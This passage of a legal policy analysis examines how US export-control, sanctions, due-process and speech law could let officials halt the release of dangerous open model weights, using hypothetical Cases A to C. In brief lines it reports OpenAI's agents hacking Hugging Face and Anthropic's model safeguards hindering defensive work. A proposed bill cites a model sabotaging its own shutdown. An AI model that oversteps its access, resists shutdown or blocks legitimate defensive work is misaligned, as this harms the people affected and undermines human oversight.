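When BIS skips notice and comment, it usually relies on 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), which exempts its work under ECRA from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS treats this as routine. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a short rule from early November, uses just one sentence, citing § 4821(a), to explain why BIS had not asked for comments.

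Some duties survive the exemption:

- BIS cannot enforce a secret rule. It must publish the text or give the company actual notice of it. Filing a rule for public inspection at the Federal Register counts as publication for this purpose, and emailing a letter to the developer counts as actual notice.
- ECRA requires the President to notify two congressional committees before BIS amends its regulations, though it sets no minimum period.
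- The Congressional Review Act normally delays a major rule by 60 days. BIS can avoid the delay by making a good-cause finding, so it should write one even though ECRA excuses it from asking for comments.
- The budget office's review comes from an executive order, which the White House can waive.

Section 4817's own notice and comment requirement for emerging technologies also survives, because it does not come from the APA.

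The government could reply that the public has already had its chance to comment, because in November 2018 BIS published a notice asking how it should identify emerging technologies, with AI among its 14 categories. But the notice described broad fields such as deep learning, and nobody in 2018 could have discussed this model. The government could also identify the technology in an interim final rule and take comments afterwards. A court might accept that, since Congress did not say when the comment period must take place, but comments that arrive after the decision can hardly be part of the process of making it.

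### How fast BIS has moved

The best recent example of a rule issued without prior comment is the interim final rule on remote access to AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting time on them in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send such chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on Monday 16 November, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on Thursday, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce cited ECRA as its authority to skip prior comment.

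The three-day wait happens to match Case A. Dates for some earlier rules appear in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* and Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025).

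| Rule | Federal Register printed it | It took effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2023 | 25 October | 17 November | Comments closed on 18 December |
| Chip controls, 2024 | 5 December | 2 December | Some duties began on 31 December |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | 15 January | 13 January | Most duties were due to begin on 15 May, but BIS never enforced them |
| Rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, 2025 | 30 September | 29 September | BIS suspended it on 10 November |
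| Remote access to chips, 2026 | 19 November | 19 November | Data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence |

Three of the five took effect before the Federal Register printed them. BIS made the affiliates rule binding on the day it went on public inspection, and could do the same on Friday morning in Case A.

These dates leave out the time spent drafting. The remote-access rule is 132 pages long and came 18 months after BIS announced that it would replace the Diffusion Rule. Other parts of the government also had to press for it to be issued. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed. A one-paragraph rule on weights would need far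 less text, but the same disagreement could easily take three days.

The November rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed entry 4E091 on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. Officials can no longer rely on that entry, even to stop a private transfer.

### How little a court may review

In 2020 the Trump administration moved most gun files from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's weaker controls. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued under the APA, and a trial judge in Seattle blocked part of the move. The Ninth Circuit reversed him 2–1 in *Washington v. Department of State* (2021). It held that the Arms Export Control Act barred judicial review of State's decision and § 4821(a) barred review of Commerce's, so the court could not consider whether either department had followed the APA.

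The ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where the developer in Case A may well be based. Normally a court can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. A court might strike down another agency's order for forbidding the upload without mentioning that an equally capable model is already available for download. Against BIS, the developer would have to raise that omission under the First Amendment, by arguing that the order achieves too little to justify restricting speech.

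A developer can still bring an ultra vires claim, which asks a judge to stop an agency that has exceeded its statutory authority, but the standard is hard to meet. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such a claim requires an agency to have acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute, and compared it to a Hail Mary pass. *Out of Control*, a law journal article on export rules for foreign-made products, calls court challenges to those rules "relative long shots".

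Some claims about export controls might meet the standard. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that courts can review the administration's demand for a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales because ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee for a licence application. For weights, the closest equivalent is ECRA's bar on controlling informational materials. If a developer could show that weights are informational and that no exception applies, it could argue that BIS had done something Congress prohibited. A complaint that BIS had stretched the phrase "military-intelligence end use" would probably fail, because it concerns the scope of a power rather than a prohibition on using it.

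Constitutional claims are easier to bring. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights, although the statute left dismissals to the director's discretion. The Court said Congress must clearly say so if it wants to bar such claims. Section 4821(a) mentions only the APA, so a judge could hear the developer's First Amendment case in full.

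### Due process and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking property or liberty without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The leading case on national security orders against companies is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon, some of them near restricted Navy airspace. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute he acted under barred courts from reviewing his decision.

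The D.C. Circuit held that this bar did not cover a complaint about procedure. Ralls owned the projects under state law, so before losing them it was entitled to know what the government planned to do, to see the unclassified evidence and to rebut it. The government could keep the classified evidence secret. The ruling came almost two years after Obama's order and did not give the wind farms back to Ralls.

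The developer in Case A also owns the files as property, and a letter takes away one of their main uses. Mark and Scher think due process is a minor risk for a licensing system, but they advise lawmakers to say exactly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Without such a law, a court would start from the ordinary position that, until the letter arrived, the company was free to publish on Friday.

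The government does not always have to hold a hearing before it acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately and hear the owner soon afterwards. BIS could rely on the same principle if its letter included an unclassified summary of the evaluation and offered the developer a meeting within days. It would be unwise to send an order without these and wait for the company to complain. In August, Judge Lin held in the supply-chain case that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a fair process.

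Due process also requires fair warning of what the law forbids. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now claims that some of the remote computing services in its November rule had needed a licence since 2023, which surprised the industry. If BIS claimed that publishing weights had always needed a licence, a developer that had already published would have an obvious defence. A letter that applies only from delivery avoids this argument.

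### Reading an old statute to cover weights

Until 2024, a court that found a statute ambiguous generally had to accept the agency's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still give an agency discretion within limits. Moloney (2025) worries about the effect on BIS, which relies heavily on broad phrases such as "national security".

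*Loper Bright* may help a developer less than it seems to, because the Court based its ruling on the APA's section on judicial review, and § 4821(a) exempts BIS from that section. A judge hearing an ultra vires claim would still read ECRA independently, but could not rule against BIS just because its reading was the weaker one. *Loper Bright* would matter more if the government prosecuted the developer for disobeying the letter, or sued for an injunction and had to prove that the letter was lawful.

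In such a case BIS would have to persuade the judge, who would consider how carefully the agency had reasoned and whether it had been consistent. Consistency is a problem because BIS decided in January 2025 not to control published weights, and in November 2026 it removed its only entry on weights. The government could answer that it removed a worldwide licensing system it had never enforced, and that its power to send letters about particular dangers comes from other provisions.

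The remote-access rule has a similar weakness. BIS departed from its earlier advice on cloud computing and, as WilmerHale notes, did so without the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that has not become law. If someone challenges the rule, the result may show how far judges will let BIS apply ECRA to AI without new legislation.

The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress, is another obstacle. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) when it refused to let the EPA use the Clean Air Act to shift the country away from coal power. Mark and Scher are certain that a general system for approving AI releases would raise a major question, and they conclude that existing law does not authorise such a system.

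That seems right for a permanent system covering every capable open-weight model. A letter about one dangerous model covers much less, and the government would not be claiming a wholly new kind of power, because it licensed exports of encryption software for decades. Its lawyers would also argue that the doctrine should not apply in national security cases, but three justices applied it to emergency economic powers in *Learning Resources*. If BIS sent the same letter to every large open-weight developer, a judge might reasonably treat the letters as a general policy.

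Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, observes that judges still mostly defer when the government cites national security to restrict trade, an approach that dates from a time when it rarely did so. Evans wants a new framework now that the government does this often. An official should not assume that judges will keep deferring.

### Who could sue, and how soon

A developer that receives a letter can clearly sue, because the order binds it and threatens its executives with prison, but it may choose not to. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) pointed out that the payments on chip exports might go unchallenged because the companies most obviously harmed had apparently accepted the deal. Anthropic likewise negotiated in June, and a customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court instead.

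A hosting site can sue if BIS sends it a letter, or if it faces a real risk of prosecution for accepting the files. Someone who wants to download the model would find it harder to sue, because in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a broad "right to listen" and required a specific connection between the listener and the speaker. A hospital that had arranged to build a product on the model might have such a connection, but someone who was merely curious would not. Neither a hosting site nor a downloader could do much if the developer no longer wanted to publish, because a court that lifted the letter could not make the company upload the files.

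If the developer received the letter on Wednesday evening, it could file suit on Thursday and ask for a hearing on Friday morning. The judge's decision would be difficult, because suspending the letter for even an hour would let the developer publish the weights irreversibly. The Fifth Circuit left the restriction on gun files in place in 2016 for this reason. A careful judge would probably keep the letter in force and hold a full hearing within a week or two. TikTok waited nine days for its order in 2020, but that order could be reversed later with no permanent effect. If the judge ruled for the developer, the Justice Department would ask an appeals court for a stay the same day.

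### One company or everyone

The Supreme Court distinguishes between rules for everybody and decisions about particular people. In 1915 it held that Colorado could raise property valuations across Denver without hearing each owner, because voters can protect themselves against a general measure through politics. A few owners singled out on their own facts, however, are entitled to a hearing. The government can therefore send a company an export letter without public comment, but it owes that company much more individual procedure than it owes each developer covered by a general rule.

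A letter is also easier to attack as unfair than a general rule. The developer would ask why BIS had stopped its model and left a rival's alone, and would search officials' emails for signs of a grudge. The comparison tests that the government would need for an injunction would also help BIS justify its choice, if it had the results before it sent the letter. A general rule with a stated threshold avoids some of that suspicion, but a badly chosen threshold can catch harmless models, which makes the rule harder to defend under the First Amendment.

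A general rule should also survive a defeat in court better, because one developer's victory would leave it in force against the others. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot block a policy for people who have not sued. Courts may still set aside a whole rule under the APA, but § 4821(a) appears to prevent that here. Keeping the rule in force would hardly matter for the model in dispute, since the winner could release its weights to the whole world.

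The executive branch has been a greater threat to these measures than the courts have. Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. BIS suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks, during a trade truce with China, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. A developer that wanted to publish might therefore do better to lobby the White House in the first week than to go to court.

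## Foreign developers and US hosting sites

An American developer that challenges a BIS letter in court has to obey it in the meantime. The Chinese developer in Case B has no office, staff or bank account within reach of an American judge, so it can ignore the letter. Officials can pressure the company from a distance or send the order to someone who must obey it, most likely the American site where the company plans to post its weights.

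### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law separates a country's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. Congress can forbid conduct that happens entirely in Beijing if that conduct has enough connection with the United States, such as involving an American component or harming Americans. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise, which it did in ECRA by covering shipments from one foreign country to another.

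Enforcement is much harder. FBI agents cannot search an office in Beijing without China's permission, the two countries have no extradition treaty, and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to collect a fine for BIS. The US government therefore tends to act against a foreign company's suppliers, banks and travelling executives. In April 2018 Commerce cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American parts, and about three weeks later ZTE said that its main operations had stopped. That was quick for a trade sanction but would be too slow for Case B. Cutting off parts also wouldn't prevent a developer from uploading a model it had already finished.

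Only China's government could stop the developer by Friday. Its Commerce Ministry has urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026), and an American official could send the evaluation to Beijing through that dialogue. Chinese officials would have their own reasons to worry about a model that helps people make pathogens. But if the danger is hacking, they might mainly learn from the evaluation that they have a useful new weapon.

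### Weights trained abroad on American chips

BIS can control some products that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9 of the EAR, a foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. The rule has several versions, and most of them apply only if the item is going to a particular country, company or use. In 2020 BIS used one version against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and factories in Taiwan that made chips with American tools then needed a licence to supply it. BIS added two more versions in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs noted.

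The AI Diffusion Rule extended this method to weights. According to The National Law Review, a new paragraph, 734.9(l), covered weights trained anywhere in the world in a facility built around American AI chips. It treated a data centre roughly as the older versions treat a factory. BIS did not enforce any of the rule before rescinding it in November 2026.

In theory, the paragraph might have covered Kimi K3 for about ten days in July 2026. The Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, Moonshot had announced the model but not yet published the weights, and American officials said Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia chips. BIS would also have had to show that training took at least 10^26 operations, which outsiders could only estimate. Even if BIS had shown this, the exclusion for published weights would have applied once Moonshot uploaded them.

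Without 734.9(l), the government would have difficulty arguing that weights trained on American chips are subject to the EAR. The chip may be a direct product of American technology, but the weights are made later, by using the chip. If that counted as "direct", the rule would also cover weather forecasts and animated films computed on Nvidia hardware. If the developer trained its model on an American model's outputs, the government could say that the weights are a product of American software, but the existing versions of the direct product rule depend on listed technology or software, and BIS no longer lists AI models.

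BIS could quickly reissue a foreign direct product rule for model weights, but the rule would matter mainly if the developer posted its weights on a Chinese site, where BIS could not easily enforce it. In Case B, the files would travel from China to a server in the United States. Once there, they would be subject to the EAR even without the new rule, as almost anything in the country is, unless the exclusion for published material applied. Where the model was trained would make no difference.

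### What Americans may do for a foreign developer

BIS can also restrict what US persons do, wherever they are. Section 744.6 of the EAR bars them from supporting biological or chemical weapons, or certain foreign military-intelligence activities, without a licence. Support includes performing a service that the person knows may assist such a use, even if the items involved are not subject to the EAR. When BIS extended these restrictions to support for advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

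An American engineer at the developer in Case B would have to take a BIS letter seriously, but a Chinese colleague could upload the weights instead. A letter to the hosting site would be more useful. If BIS told the site that hosting this model might support biological weapons, the site would need a licence to continue, and it might not be a defence that the weights were already public. The site would argue that BIS cannot use section 744.6 to control publishing that BIS chose to leave uncontrolled in section 734.7. No court has considered this argument. For a hacking model, BIS would also have to link the hosting to foreign military intelligence.

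BIS has applied similar reasoning to computing power. In May 2025 it warned that supplying advanced chips or services to data centres that train models for Chinese companies is a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that a foreign company that does the training could be blacklisted.

### What Washington did about Kimi K3

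K3 is the best test so far of how the government reacts to a powerful Chinese open-weight model, although officials' public complaints were about how Moonshot had made it, not about any finding like the one in Case B. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built a system for large-scale distillation of American models that was hard to detect. He also said the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used additional computing power in Thailand. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* adds that BIS was investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

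Not all of the alleged conduct would be a violation, even if it happened. Getting restricted servers into China without a licence would be illegal, but BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Smuggled chips would give BIS a reason to punish the people who bought, sold or used them, but would not give it control over the weights.

Officials discussed much broader measures, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with makers of Chinese open models, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House had also discussed an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs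 blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which relays Axios, reports that Commerce drafted rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025 under its supply-chain powers. The administration dropped them because some officials thought they would slow American innovation.

The technology industry objected almost immediately. On 22 July, 179 start-ups signed a letter against a ban, claiming that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models, according to Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026). Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic had not signed by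 the end of July. Both had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, according to the New York Times.

Many of these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, and closed developers lose customers to them. The letters were also about broad restrictions, and say little about what to do with one model that has failed a specific test. Similarly, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says that this doesn't justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

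In August the administration retreated and said it would concentrate on making American models more competitive. Since then it has acted around the edges:

- On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products based on DeepSeek, another Chinese model, from their systems. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of AI trade secrets on the same day.
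- On 19 November the rule on remote access to chips took effect.
- On 23 November Commerce blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and companies linked to Megaspeed, a cloud business, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. It had made no additions since October 2025, as Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes, and Moonshot does not appear among the companies reported in November.

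The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. None of this prohibits Americans from downloading K3.

The chip rule may matter most in the long run. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that its next flagship model could be delayed until around mid-2027. Khawam argues that export controls still work on open-weight models at the right chokepoints, and access to training chips is plausibly one of them. The rule would not help in Case B, where the developer has already finished training.

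### What a blacklisting changes for someone who downloads

The trade blacklist in these discussions is the Entity List, which BIS keeps under the EAR. Sending a listed company items subject to the EAR requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The list restricts what a listed laboratory receives, and an American who downloads its free weights sends it nothing. Hindustan Times is therefore wrong to suggest that listing Chinese laboratories would require American companies to get a licence to use their models.

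Commerce added Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025. In July 2026 Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to analyse and contain an attack by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 had hindered that work. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of CNBC's reporting, quotes a Hugging Face executive on the episode. Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the list in March 2025 for allegedly developing large models for military purposes, and the academy has also kept models on Hugging Face.

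Treasury's blocking sanctions are stricter because they restrict both what Americans provide to a sanctioned party and what they receive from it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing American technology, and since 2023 a statute has provided for sanctions over significant theft of trade secrets. Whether distillation counts as such theft is unsettled, because the American developer gave its model's answers to anyone with an account.

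The table assumes that the government has listed Moonshot and has not issued any special licence.

| What an American does | Entity List | Treasury blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the free weights | Legal | Unclear, because the Berman Amendment may protect it |
| Runs a copy downloaded before the listing | Legal | Probably legal |
| Pays Moonshot to use its hosted model | Legal | Illegal |
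| Signs the agreement that Moonshot requires from large hosts | Usually legal | Illegal |
| Sells Moonshot advanced chips | Needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse | Illegal |

The fourth row is there because K3 is not free for everyone. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that the model's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sanctions would therefore affect a big cloud company much more than a student with a copy. Many American companies would probably stop using the model anyway, because their lawyers would not want to risk breaking an unclear rule for the sake of free software.

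Some people see that caution as the aim. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described a policy of creating just enough regulatory risk to deter heavily regulated companies. He warned against scaring the largest cloud companies too, because this would "drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A policy like this could reduce ordinary use of a dangerous model without affecting attackers, who don't try to comply with regulations.

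### Banning technology from a foreign adversary

Unlike the Entity List, the supply-chain power that Commerce considered using in 2025 applies directly to Americans who buy or use foreign technology. President Trump created it in May 2019 with Executive Order 13873, which rests on IEEPA. The Commerce Secretary can forbid an American to acquire, import, install or use information technology if two conditions are met:

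- The supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. China and Russia are both on Commerce's list of adversaries.
- The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage to American technology or of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

Under 15 CFR Part 791, Commerce normally investigates, makes an initial decision, gives the companies 30 days to respond, and then decides whether to ban the transactions or allow them on conditions.

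Commerce's first ban under this procedure was against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Commerce opened the case in 2021, made its initial decision in October 2023, and announced the ban on 20 June 2024. Kaspersky had to stop taking on American customers on 20 July and stop sending updates on 29 September. The whole case took about three years, including the 101 days from the announcement to the end of updates. Commerce did not penalise people who kept using copies they already had.

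Commerce could move faster against a single model, but the legal theory fits model weights less well than it fit Kaspersky's antivirus software. Commerce feared that Russia might make Kaspersky misuse the software, which could read nearly every file on a computer and which the company could change through an update. Weights on an American company's own server do not send data to China, and Moonshot cannot change them. The government could argue that a model might contain a hidden flaw or write insecure code for its users. But if its real concern is that attackers will use the model, keeping it away from law-abiding American companies does little to reduce that danger.

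Because the order rests on IEEPA, the Berman Amendment limits it too. Opponents could challenge a ban on importing the weights in Case B by arguing that weights are informational materials. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that Congress has so far restricted Chinese models only in places the government controls, such as Pentagon systems and federal contracts. In December 2025, Congress ordered DeepSeek removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

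### Orders to American hosts

In Case B, the best time to act is after the developer uploads its files to a private Hugging Face page and before it makes the page public. At that point the files are unpublished, and they are in the United States if Hugging Face stores them there. BIS could send Hugging Face an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before letting anyone abroad download them. The letter would cite the same authorities as in Case A and could arrive by Wednesday evening. As in Case A, it would in practice keep the page closed to everyone.

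The developer would then post the weights somewhere else. Chinese developers already use ModelScope, a hosting site that Alibaba runs, and Americans can download from it. The letter might still delay the developer by a day or two, and the developer might lose much of its audience, because many companies' tools fetch models from Hugging Face automatically.

In Case C, where the page is already public, BIS would first have to amend section 734.7 or win the argument about section 744.6. If it had the authority, it could order the site to:

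1. Stop downloads of the original files, and of copies and compressed versions on other users' pages.
2. Block new uploads of the same files, which it can recognise by a digital fingerprint. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the fingerprint, so staff would also have to search by name and by the model's structure.
3. Report how many complete downloads there were and which large mirrors it knows about.
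4. Keep its logs. Federal law already lets the government require an online service to preserve records for 90 days, although reading them usually takes a warrant, court order or subpoena.

Cloud companies that received the weights early would need separate letters, and officials would have to decide whether those companies could keep running the model for customers. If allowed to continue, the companies might detect an attacker and close the account. An attacker with a copy of the weights would avoid a hosted service, but many less capable users would find it easier than running K3 themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly supports relying on the firms that provide access, and describes export controls on open models as costly failures.

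A host might invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Section 230 would probably block a lawsuit against Hugging Face by the victims of an attack, and most state laws punishing it for hosting the weights. It could also block some court orders. In 2018 the California Supreme Court refused to make Yelp delete a customer's defamatory reviews, and three of the four justices in the majority relied on section 230.

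Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, so prosecutors could charge the site with an export crime if it wilfully disobeyed a valid BIS letter. A civil fine is less certain, because the exception covers only criminal statutes. The government would argue that the fine punished the site for the site's own exports, and the site would reply that deciding whether to remove a user's file is what publishers do. A site that removes the weights voluntarily faces little legal risk from the developer, since section 230 also protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material.

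Even a perfect takedown would leave copies abroad. A researcher in Paris who downloaded the weights before it broke no American law and has no duty to delete them. She can put them on a French server or share them by BitTorrent, and anyone in the United States can then download them. To stop that, the government would have to block foreign websites, which no general US statute lets it do for dangerous files. In *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, Semafor's technology editor argued that software can't be stopped at the border and that the answer is to strengthen defences. That is probably right about determined users, but a takedown could still give hospitals and power companies a little time before casual attackers had the model.

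### The TikTok law

Congress has once ordered American companies to stop distributing a particular foreign program, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. The House passed the TikTok bill by 352 votes to 65 on 13 March 2024, eight days after its introduction, and President Biden signed a revised version on 24 April. The law forbade app stores and internet hosting services to distribute, maintain or update TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $5,000 for every American user it served.

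TikTok sued in May. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it on 6 December, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January and decided it a week later. That decision came 318 days after the bill was introduced, even though Congress and the courts were both hurrying.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, a reason unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. They found that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary, since TikTok could continue under a new owner. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it did not decide whether fear of Chinese propaganda alone would have justified the law.

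A government lawyer in Case B would cite the ruling because the justices deferred to a national security forecast and the law was enforced through American hosts. But weights running on an American computer do not collect data for China, so the government would need a different justification. Selling the model also would not make it safe. And Congress had written a specific statute after long investigation and secret briefings, whereas BIS would be relying on general export law and Tuesday's test.

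The TikTok statute would not cover the weights. The President can apply it to other applications controlled by foreign adversaries, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and let people create accounts and share content with each other. He must also give at least 30 days' public notice, and the owner then normally has 270 days to sell.

The TikTok law also shows that a ban depends on the President's willingness to enforce it. TikTok went offline for less than a day. On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times.

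### Foreign speakers and American readers

A Chinese developer probably cannot invoke the First Amendment. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight AIDS. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), it ruled 5–3 that those groups' foreign affiliates had no such protection. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are closely linked to American ones. The developer in Case B has no US office, so its position is even weaker.

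That removes one plaintiff, but the people who want the weights have rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office had held back a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, addressed to Corliss Lamont, under a law that required Americans to return a postcard to receive communist mail. The Court ruled for Lamont unanimously, because having to ask the government for such literature would deter people from reading it. Justice Brennan explained in a concurrence that the case did not depend on whether foreign governments had any right to send the material, because Americans had a right to receive it.

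If weights are speech, an order to block a Chinese model is harder to defend under *Lamont* than the reply card was, because the reader cannot get the files even by asking. The government would answer that the Post Office was worried about ideas, while BIS is worried about an attack. It could also cite *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest but upheld the refusal because officials had given a legitimate reason for it. That decision depended on the government's unusually broad power over immigration, and a judge might not apply it to model weights.

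Hugging Face could sue based on its own rights, without relying on those of the developer or the site's users. It could argue that choosing which models to offer is editing, as the Supreme Court said of social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice*. That argument is weaker if the site accepts nearly everything people upload.

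## What a new statute would have to provide

Congress wrote every law available in Case A for some other purpose. A statute written to stop the publication of model weights could survive in court while letting an official hold a release within hours, but no bill Congress has considered would quite do that.

### Past and pending bills

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have amended ECRA to give the Commerce Department express power over exports of dangerous AI systems. It would also have removed obstacles in IEEPA to controlling models that anyone can download. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–3, but the full House never voted on it. Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616 on 19 December 2024, which would have set up an office in Commerce to review frontier models before deployment. Both bills expired when that Congress ended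 two weeks later.

The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of American technology, passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law. It would have helped Commerce defend its June directive against Anthropic, but it would add little in Case A, where the weights themselves would leave the country.

The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to what an official would need. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July 2026, days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

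The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has already occurred. Examples include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so Tuesday's evaluation in Case A could not trigger an order.

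The bill also covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar mechanism and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that only gives its weights away would be exempt.

The bill would require a large developer to maintain the ability to shut its model down, but a developer that publishes weights can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Read literally, the requirement could forbid the largest developers from publishing weights. I doubt the sponsors intended this. The Secretary could avoid it when defining which developers are covered, because the bill requires the Secretary to consider how a developer makes its weights available.

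Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but would let the company decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in September, but Senator Rand Paul objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and others proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The department could not be set up in time to help with a release this Friday.

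### The defence bill and the next Congress

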